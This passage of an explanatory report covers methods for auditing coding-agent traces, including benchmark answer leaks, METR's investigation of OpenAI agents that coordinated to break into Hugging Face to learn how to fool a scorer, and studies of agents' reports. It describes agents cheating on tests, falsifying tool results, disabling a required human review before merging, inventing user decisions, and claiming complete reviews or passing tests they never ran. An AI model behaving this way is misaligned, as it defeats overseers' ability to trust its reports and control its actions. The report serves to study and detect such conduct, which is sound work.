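To measure a judge's catch rate, the analyst needs runs known to contain misconduct, which impossible tasks can supply. *Truthgate* (2026) describes tests of three Claude 5.5 models on programming exercises that no honest solution can pass, so every pass involves cheating. However, all the unprompted cheating was special-casing, so these runs would not show how well a judge detects an agent that looks up the fix.

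### Leaked answers and corrected scores

At the AI company Poolside, where Adams and colleagues work on evaluations, a model still in training jumped 20% on SWE-Bench Pro over a weekend, to about 64%. Its scores on other benchmarks did not rise similarly. The agent's copies of the projects still contained commits from after the bug report, including the developers' fix, and the agent had searched them. After Poolside removed those commits, agents looked for the fix on GitHub, in web archives and in package collections.

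Jain measured the effect of such leaks on scores. In 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, the agent found the fix on the web in 57% and in the leaked project history in 9%. Cursor then removed the project history and blocked the network, except for downloading packages, and ran the benchmarks again:

| Benchmark | Model | Original score | Score with history and web closed |
|---|---|---|---|
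| SWE-Bench Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.3% | 76.1% |

Cursor closed both sources at once, so these results do not isolate the effect of the leaked history. The web probably accounted for most of Claude Opus 4.8's fall, since the agent used it far more often than the history. The leaks also distorted the comparison between models. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Claude Opus 4.8's lead over Opus 4.6 shrank from 14.8 points to 6.0 after the sources were closed.

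Cursor stands to benefit from this result because it prefers benchmarks built from private code and promotes one of its own. But its model, Composer 2.5, had the largest fall in the study. The makers of SWE-bench have since removed later commits from the copies they distribute. The leak had not always helped agents. NIST found that Claude Opus 4 sometimes viewed later commits on SWE-bench Verified, but found no case of it viewing the fix for its own task.

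Running the tasks again gives a very different correction from simply counting every copied fix as a failure. The latter would have lowered Claude Opus 4.8's score on SWE-Bench Pro to about 32%:

87.1% × (1 − 0.63) ≈ 32%

The agent scored 73.0% in the new runs, so it could solve many of the tasks on which it had copied the fix. This score is still only an estimate of how well it repairs bugs unaided. Blocking web access and removing all history also takes away documentation and older commits that a developer could properly use, and the model may have memorised some of the fixes.

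Ludwig and colleagues obtained corrected scores in two ways, by closing the network and by telling agents to work independently. They had already removed later commits from the projects. These are the average pass rates on SWE-bench Multilingual:

| Model | Standard | Network off | Told to work independently | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 80.6% | 71.2% | 73.4% | 73.1% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 87.7% | 75.1% | 75.3% | 75.0% |
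| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 89.6% | 76.9% | 76.9% | 79.0% |

For each model, the three corrected scores are within about two points of each other. Two such different methods would be unlikely to agree this closely if either had badly damaged the agents' ordinary work. The judges also found attempts in 61% to 90% of runs without the instruction, but in only 10% to 14% with it. That fall may be overstated, because the judges missed the most attempts in the settings with the instruction.

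*PERFOPT-Bench* (2026) tests how much agents can speed up programs. An audit of the traces found seven results that depended on shortcuts, including an apparent 493-fold speedup. The researchers discarded one of the seven as too dubious to correct and reran the other six under explicit rules, which gave speedups of 1.0 to 13.1 times.

### METR's investigation of OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is based on about 1,300 traces, which include the models' unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents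 exchanged.

The investigators used the traces to establish much of what the agents did. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate, and about 700 of those joined the attack. The investigators matched messages to the actions that had sent them to work out which agents took part, in what order, and which ones assigned work to others. They also checked 100 randomly chosen messages and found that their traces covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity on the main message board.

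The agents' reasoning also showed why they attacked Hugging Face, which their actions alone would not have. According to METR, they mainly wanted to learn how an automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many of them had tasks that were impossible to complete in the required way, and they believed the scorer would read their traces and reject answers obtained by other means. METR's understanding is that OpenAI was not running any such check. The agents did not need to steal the answers, because within hours of starting to communicate they had worked out how to generate them. Agents also wrote that the attack was outside their task, then joined it anyway.

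METR found that at least 20% of the agents expressed a clear interest in falsifying their own traces. An earlier estimate, based on looser criteria, was around 50%. At least 96 traces, about 7%, contained falsified tool results. The ones METR found were small, obvious tests in which the recorded output did not match the recorded command. METR saw no agent use falsified results to make a cheat look legitimate.

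Other questions remained open for several reasons:

- Most of the traces lacked a small part of the agent's activity, and a sufficiently skilful falsification might have left no sign.
- Many traces ran to millions of tokens, so METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. It made errors that took time to notice, and one of its summaries failed to make clear that an agent's action was malicious and deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it misled the investigators deliberately.
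- OpenAI had withdrawn the main model involved, so METR could not run it again to test what had caused the behaviour.
- The agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report. METR says the removals did not affect its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

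Denying the agent access to the record of its actions avoids part of the first problem. *Truthgate* describes a system that runs each agent in its own isolated environment and keeps signed records of its tool calls where the agent cannot access them. An analyst can then compare the agent's trace with a record the agent could not have changed.

### Stated reasoning as evidence of intention

An agent's stated reasoning can reveal shortcuts that its actions alone would not. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) reports that an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning detected many cases of cheating. In one of Gui's runs, GLM-5.3 Flash wrote that it remembered a later fix in FFmpeg, then tried and failed to download the current code. The failed download alone would not show an analyst what the agent was looking for.

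A written plan to find the published fix, followed by an attempt to find it, is good evidence that the agent acted intentionally. The lack of a written plan is much weaker evidence that it did not, because the provider may have hidden the reasoning or the model may not have written its reasons down. Ludwig and colleagues do not count speculation about the developers' code as an attempt unless the agent acts on what it claims to remember.

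Agents may also behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. In a case Jain describes, an agent tried to reproduce a bug with a copy of the program that already contained the fix. When the bug did not appear, the agent inferred that someone had fixed it and began looking for the fix. The suspicion was visible in the trace and led to a shortcut. In another run, a similar suspicion could make an agent behave better than usual or omit its real reasons from the trace.

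OpenAI's agents planned openly to deceive the scorer, apparently because they did not expect it to read their reasoning. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, writes in a summary that the agents rarely seemed to want to deceive people. This finding also relies on the agents' written reasoning, so it would be less reliable for agents that expected people to read it.

*Truthgate* provides some evidence on how agents respond to being watched. Adding any of four one-sentence notices to the instructions cut cheating by Claude Sonnet 5.5 by 64% to 95%, with no measurable loss of honest passes. The remaining cheating did not move to a channel described as unrecorded when one was offered. Because the notices had this effect, a cheating rate measured with a warning in the prompt is a poor guide to how often the same agent cheats without one.

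An audit should therefore record the attempt, its success and the evidence of intention separately, as in these cases from CAISI's and Gui's traces:

| What the agent did | Did it obtain the fix or a pass? | Was a shortcut intended? |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash searched for a later fix to the Linux kernel | It did not find the fix | Yes, according to its reasoning |
| Claude Opus 4 searched a project's history for a number and came across a later change to the tests | It did not find the fix | Unclear, because searching the history is normal work |
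| o4-mini switched off a failing check instead of removing the duplicate values that triggered it | It passed | Unclear, because it may have thought the check was wrong |

The o4-mini run should not count as a genuine repair, whatever the agent intended. Calling it deliberate cheating would require more evidence, such as reasoning that mentions the tests, or repeated runs in which the agent disables the check only when it cannot find a proper repair.

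## Checking the agent's report against its trace

When a coding agent finishes a task, it usually writes a short report of what it did, and many developers read that instead of the trace. In the size-parsing run, the agent reported that the full test suite passed, although it had run only one test file. Comparing the report with the trace exposes such errors and takes much less work than reading the whole trace.

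### Matching claims to steps

The procedure below combines rules from Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* and from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026):

1. List every statement about what the agent did, found or checked. Leave out plans, questions and clearly labelled estimates.
2. For each statement, look for an earlier result in the trace that concerns the same file, the same version and the same conditions.
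3. Mark the claim as supported, contradicted or missing its evidence.
4. Check whether the agent disclosed that particular gap elsewhere in the same message. An offer to help with any problems does not disclose that it never ran the tests.

An agent doesn't have to test everything. A missing test makes the report wrong only if the agent claimed something that depends on one.

Suppose a developer asks an agent to review the 40 files of a payment service for security problems and fix any it finds. The agent reports that it reviewed all 40 files, found and fixed two problems, and passed all the tests. It adds that no other file contains a password.

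| Claim | Evidence in the trace | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| It reviewed all 40 files | Step 2 lists 40 files, but later results contain text from only 28 | Contradicted |
| `config.py` contained a password | Step 9 displays the password | Supported |
| `refunds.py` lacked a permission check | Step 21 displays the function without one | Supported |
| It fixed both problems | Steps 30 and 31 edit the two files, but no step tries a refund without permission | Edits supported, effect missing |
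| All the tests pass | Step 33 runs one of six test files | Missing |
| No other file contains a password | Step 10 searches all 40 files for the word "password" | Missing for passwords under other names |

To arrive at 28, the analyst has to check the returned text rather than the commands, because one command can display every file in a folder and the scaffold may cut its output short. Files that a sub-agent read also count. The search at step 10 covered all 40 files, but it showed only that most of them did not contain one particular word.

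Skipping 12 files can easily hide a serious problem. If three files each contained a defect and the agent had picked its 28 files at random, the chance that it opened all three would be:

(28 × 27 × 26) / (40 × 39 × 38) ≈ 33%

An accurate report would name the 12 unopened files and the one test file that the agent ran.

### Reviews that skip files

OverclaimBench measures how often agents do this. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave 12 agents five review tasks, such as auditing a billing service or checking 240 mathematical proofs. The tasks ranged from 100 files to 519 documents, but each fitted within the context of every proprietary model tested. The prompts asked the agents to explain how they had scoped their reviews. Each agent attempted each task 20 times, except for three tasks that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused,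 which left 1,140 runs.

The rule for counting a file was generous. An agent got credit for a file if a single line found only in that file appeared in any tool result. An LLM judge then compared the agent's report with the list of files it had and had not touched. Smyth and colleagues had also planted between one and four defects in each task:

| What the agent did | Runs | Planted defects missed |
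|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 (32.1%) | 32.4% |
| Skipped files and said so | 152 (13.3%) | 76.8% |
| Skipped files and did not mention it | 213 (18.7%) | 42.0% |
| Skipped files and claimed a complete review | 409 (35.9%) | 58.2% |

Agents skipped at least one file in 67.9% of runs, and in 80.4% of those runs they did not tell the user. The second figure ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna. When Claude Opus 5 skipped files, it always either admitted the gap or falsely claimed a complete review, whereas Grok 4.6 usually did not mention the gap.

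Runs that falsely claimed completeness missed planted defects 1.8 times as often as runs that touched every file. Agents reported 83.2% of the defects when they had read all the relevant lines, and only 1.8% when they had not. The false claim itself did not cause the misses. Runs that admitted a gap missed even more defects, partly because many of those runs were on the proof task, where the defects were harder to spot. But admitting the gap lets a developer finish the review, which they have no reason to do if they believe it is complete.

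Even when an agent truthfully reports that it opened every file, it may not have read them carefully. In 17.8% of the runs where the agent opened every file, it read less than half of the lines.

Smyth and colleagues also ran 1,200 reviews in which they either required or prohibited sub-agents. Incomplete reviews fell from 342 of 600 when sub-agents were prohibited to 195 of 600 when they were required. Among the incomplete reviews, however, the share that misled the user rose from 80.7% to 93.8%, and the paper concludes that sub-agents do not improve honesty. Across all 600 runs in each group, misleading reports still fell from 46% to about 31% because more reviews were complete, so a developer would be better off with sub-agents.

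These rates do not apply to ordinary bug repairs. Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to demand thorough reading and refined them mainly by testing Claude Opus. Searching a large project selectively may also be reasonable, as long as the agent tells the user it did so.

### False claims in everyday work

Much of the evidence about everyday use comes from *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a public collection of real sessions gathered from GitHub. Participating developers install a tool that saves each session alongside their code and records which lines the agent wrote. By September 2026 the collection held almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 projects, including the developers' prompts and two million agent actions. In 41% of sessions, the agent wrote at least 99% of the code the developer kept.

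The developers chose to publish their sessions, so they are probably early adopters and do not represent companies with private code. Sessions whose output the developer abandoned may also be missing. Yang and colleagues, Transluce, and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich all drew on this collection, so their studies share these biases and are not fully independent.

Yang and colleagues began with cases in which a user had challenged a claim and the agent had admitted that it was wrong or unsupported. They sorted 339 such claims into four categories and 11 subtypes:

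| Category | Claims | Subtypes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 235 (69.3%) | Completeness (110), handling of particular conditions (71), an intermediate result treated as proof that something works (56) | The agent reported "Done" after pushing its changes to the wrong repository |
| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | Check results (21), actions (13), quantities (11) | The agent reported 14 pending items when the folder held ten |
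| Faulty explanations | 42 (12.4%) | Unsupported causes (25), incorrect technical rules (17) | The agent said that a tool omits a message in test mode, but the user had seen it there |
| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | Wrong object (13), wrong version (12), wrong source (3) | The agent reported a new fix as live and healthy, but the health check had covered the old version |

The percentages add up to more than 100 because some claims fall into two categories. Most of these agents had done real work. The one that pushed to the wrong repository had merged the changes and passed 225 tests, so a reviewer who checked only the test results would have found nothing wrong. The proportions cover only the problems that users noticed, and a wrong explanation is probably harder to notice than a feature that still fails.

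Yang and colleagues estimated how common unfaithful claims are by examining 435 reports from a separate random sample of sessions, one per session. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.2%), and three or more in 57 of those. One researcher labelled the reports and another verified the labels, so there is no measure of how often two people labelling independently would agree.

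They also built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim with the trace and is guided by the four categories. The baseline was the same model with a single question, asking whether it could find any unfaithful claims. The published rates for 2,356 claims imply these counts:

| | FaithDetector | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims found, out of 484 | 421 (87%) | 289 (60%) |
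| Faithful claims wrongly flagged, out of 1,872 | 42 (2%) | 78 (4%) |

About one in five claims in this sample was unfaithful. Where unfaithful claims are rarer, a larger share of the detector's flags would be false alarms. Yang and colleagues also warn that their labels may share errors with the detector, which would make the detector look more accurate than it is.

Some of the errors depend on how much evidence the checker requires. In one case, the agent reported that running `npm install` had created `package-lock.json`. The file had not existed before, and the command normally creates it. The human annotators accepted the claim, but FaithDetector flagged it because no later step confirmed that the file existed.

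Correcting a false claim typically took three more user messages and about six minutes of recorded agent activity. The averages were higher (4.3 messages and 12.7 minutes) because a few cases took much longer.

### Brevity and falsehood

A report can be accurate and still leave out most of the work. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' final messages with their logged actions in a release of SWE-chat with 5,851 sessions. On average, a report mentioned 9.4% of the actions. A language model reconstructing the types of action from the report alone recovered about a fifth of the log.

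The percentage is low mostly because the reports are short. A typical session had 59 actions and a typical report made four claims, and the method matches each claim to at most one action. Even an accurate report of that length could cover only 4 of the 59 actions, or about 7%. A sentence such as "I updated all the callers" might truthfully describe 20 edits but be matched to only one of them. Few developers would want a report that listed all 59 actions.

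Three claims that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked by hand are examples of false reports. One agent wrote that all tests passed, but it had only searched the test files, not run them. Another reported creating a pull request, but its log contained no command to create one. A third said it had pushed its changes, but its log ended with a status check. All three claims were short, and their length was unrelated to the errors.

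The study could not establish how common such false claims are, because its method for finding them failed a validation check. A language model judged whether the log supported each claim that simple matching rules could not settle. In a sample of 99 claims, the model rated 67% as supported, compared with 36% in the human coding, and agreement between the two was low (kappa = 0.185). Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore draw no conclusions from the model's overall figure of 35.3% unsupported claims. The one-in-eleven result is less vulnerable to this problem, since a lenient judge would make reports seem to cover more of the work.

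They also found that the further an agent departed from its stated plan, the more its report resembled the plan rather than the log (a correlation of 0.55). The comparison covered only the order and type of actions, so it does not prove that the reports were false. Still, when a report closely repeats the plan, an analyst should check that the agent carried out each item.

Omissions can matter even when every sentence is true. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, wrote 4,799 questions about 37 runs on SWE-bench Verified tasks and had a language model answer them from different records:

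| What the model read | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The agent's accumulated reports | 52.0% |
| Everything displayed in the terminal | 73.6% |
| The full recorded context | 92.7% |

In one Django run, the agent discovered that a password change could cause a server error for some projects when the user next visited from another device, but it did not mention this in its progress reports. A developer deciding whether to release the patch would have wanted to know, even though the omission was not a lie. On questions that two models both judged relevant to a supervisor, the gap between reports and full context was still 36 points.

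A developer can recover much of what the agent left out by asking it. When Xu and colleagues put the questions directly to the agents, 93.6% of the answers were correct. But the developer has to think of the right question, and should check any important answer against the trace.

### Severe cases in 8,600 sessions

Transluce, which makes the trace-analysis tool Docent, looked for overselling and monitor evasion in about 8,600 sessions from SWE-chat and its own staff. Overselling means giving the user a better impression of the work than the evidence supports. Monitor evasion means weakening a check on the work without the user's permission, for example by skipping a required review.

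Transluce labelled the sessions in several stages:

1. Claude Fable drafted detailed instructions for a judge from short descriptions and annotated examples, and the researchers revised them by hand.
2. They tried the instructions on 100 random sessions, checked cases that the judge had called severe, and compared the results with a small set of human labels.
3. GPT-5.6 Sol argued the opposite side of each severe case and could reject the verdict. The researchers reviewed the disagreements and revised the instructions again.
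4. Claude Opus 5 served as the judge.

A case was severe if the behaviour was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as putting unreviewed code into a live system. In one case, the agent's tool for questioning the user was broken and returned 16 empty answers. The agent invented a decision for each and saved them as the user's choices. In another, an agent switched off the rule that required a human review, merged its code and switched the rule back on.

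| Behaviour | SWE-chat: all cases | SWE-chat: severe | Transluce's staff: all cases | Transluce's staff: severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overselling | 34.7% | 1.8% | 5.7% | 0.1% |
| Monitor evasion | 14.7% | 1.9% | 0.7% | 0.0% |

The large gap between the two groups could come from their tasks, models or working habits. One SWE-chat user accounted for 41 of the severe evasion cases, possibly because that user's projects had unusually explicit review rules for agents to break. Without those cases, the severe rate would be about 1.1%. An average across sessions is therefore a poor estimate of a particular developer's risk.

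Transluce's total for overselling is close to the 37% that Yang and colleagues found, but the two figures measure different things. Yang and colleagues examined one report per session, while Transluce searched the whole session and counted a misleading claim even if the agent corrected it later. Many of Transluce's milder cases were minor, such as an agent listing a menu link as verified when it had only checked the code behind it.

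Transluce designed its labelling to avoid false accusations of severe behaviour, so it may have missed some real cases. It does not report how often the final judge agreed with people. It found omissions harder to detect than false statements, because proving that an agent never did something requires checking the entire trace.

### Using traces to direct code review

A trace can also help a reviewer decide which parts of a patch to examine. *Agent Trajectories as Evidence for Software Quality Assurance* (Ullrich, Siebert and colleagues, 2026), from the German research institute Fraunhofer IESE, proposes using traces to find the decisions that most need human attention. Agents often settle unclear requirements by themselves, and any tests they write may rest on the same assumptions as the code.

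They offer five possible criteria for choosing which decisions to review. In the size-parsing run, the agent decided at step 4 that a number without a unit means bytes, although the bug report did not say so:

| Criterion | The decision that "512" means 512 bytes |
|---|---|
| Impact: how much harm could a wrong decision do? | Every size without a unit would be wrong |
| Scope: how much of the software does it affect? | Everything that calls `parse_size` |
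| Uncertainty: how weak is the evidence for it? | The agent cited no documentation |
| Reversibility: how hard would it be to undo? | Easy now, harder once other programs rely on it |
| Validation effort: how much work is an independent check? | One question to the maintainer |

A reviewer who sees only the line `factor = 1` might not realise that it settles a question about what users expect. Luo and colleagues' experiment gives this idea some support, since reviewers found more problems when given a list of questions drawn from the trace.

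Ullrich and colleagues also describe an industrial project in which agents are moving more than a million lines of code from COBOL, an old business language, to Java. If the new program behaves differently from the old one, the agent may have overlooked the original rule, misunderstood it or implemented it incorrectly. The trace records what the agent looked up and what it received, which can help show which of these happened. Depending on the cause, the remedy might be a clearer specification, better instructions for finding information, or stricter comparisons between the two programs.

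Ullrich and colleagues report no experiment with their proposal, and they acknowledge its limits. A trace can show that an agent consulted the right document without showing that the agent understood it. It cannot establish that a decision was justified, that the resulting software is acceptable, or that changing the agent's instructions will prevent the next error. Nobody yet knows how best to combine the five criteria, or how often this kind of review would find problems that ordinary tests and code review miss.

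### Privacy, cost and simpler checks

Traces can contain passwords, customer data, private code and the names of internal servers. According to Yang and colleagues, SWE-chat sessions go through one program that removes personal information and another that removes credentials before they are released. A company should do the same before it sends traces to an outside model for checking. But redaction can remove evidence. If it replaces every server name with the same label, an analyst can no longer tell whether the agent checked the live server or a test copy.

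Checking a report takes less storage than some other kinds of trace analysis because it usually requires only the report, the final patch and the log of actions and results, not the much larger record of every request to the model.

Reading time is a bigger obstacle. At 1,500 characters (about 250 words) a minute, a SWE-bench trace of three million characters would take 33 hours to read. The accumulated reports in the study by Xu and colleagues would take about four minutes, and the full terminal display about 17. Readers who start from the report can avoid most of the reading, because a typical report has only about four claims to look up.

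Claims of completion are the best place to start checking a report. *AgentSWE* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can build other agents, found nine reports that contradicted the records, and all nine claimed completion. None of the 21 reports in which agents admitted partial completion or failure contradicted the records. With only 21 cases, the true error rate for such admissions could still be as high as 13%.

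For many claims, a developer can get a better answer without opening the trace at all:

| Claim | Simplest reliable check |
|---|---|
| All the tests pass | Run the tests again |
| The fix is in the pull request | Look at the pull request |
| The fix is live | Compare the running version with the one that contains the fix |
| The crash had a particular cause | Run a test that separates this cause from the alternatives |
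| The agent reviewed every file and found nothing else | Check the trace for the files it read |
| The user or a reviewer approved the change | Check the trace or the project's review record |

Tests and ordinary review are usually enough for a small change that is easy to undo, because they check the code directly. But they don't show how thoroughly the agent searched when it claims to have found nothing. If the agent reports no further security problems in 40 files, its patch looks the same whether it read 28 of them or all 40, so the developer has to check the trace or repeat the search.
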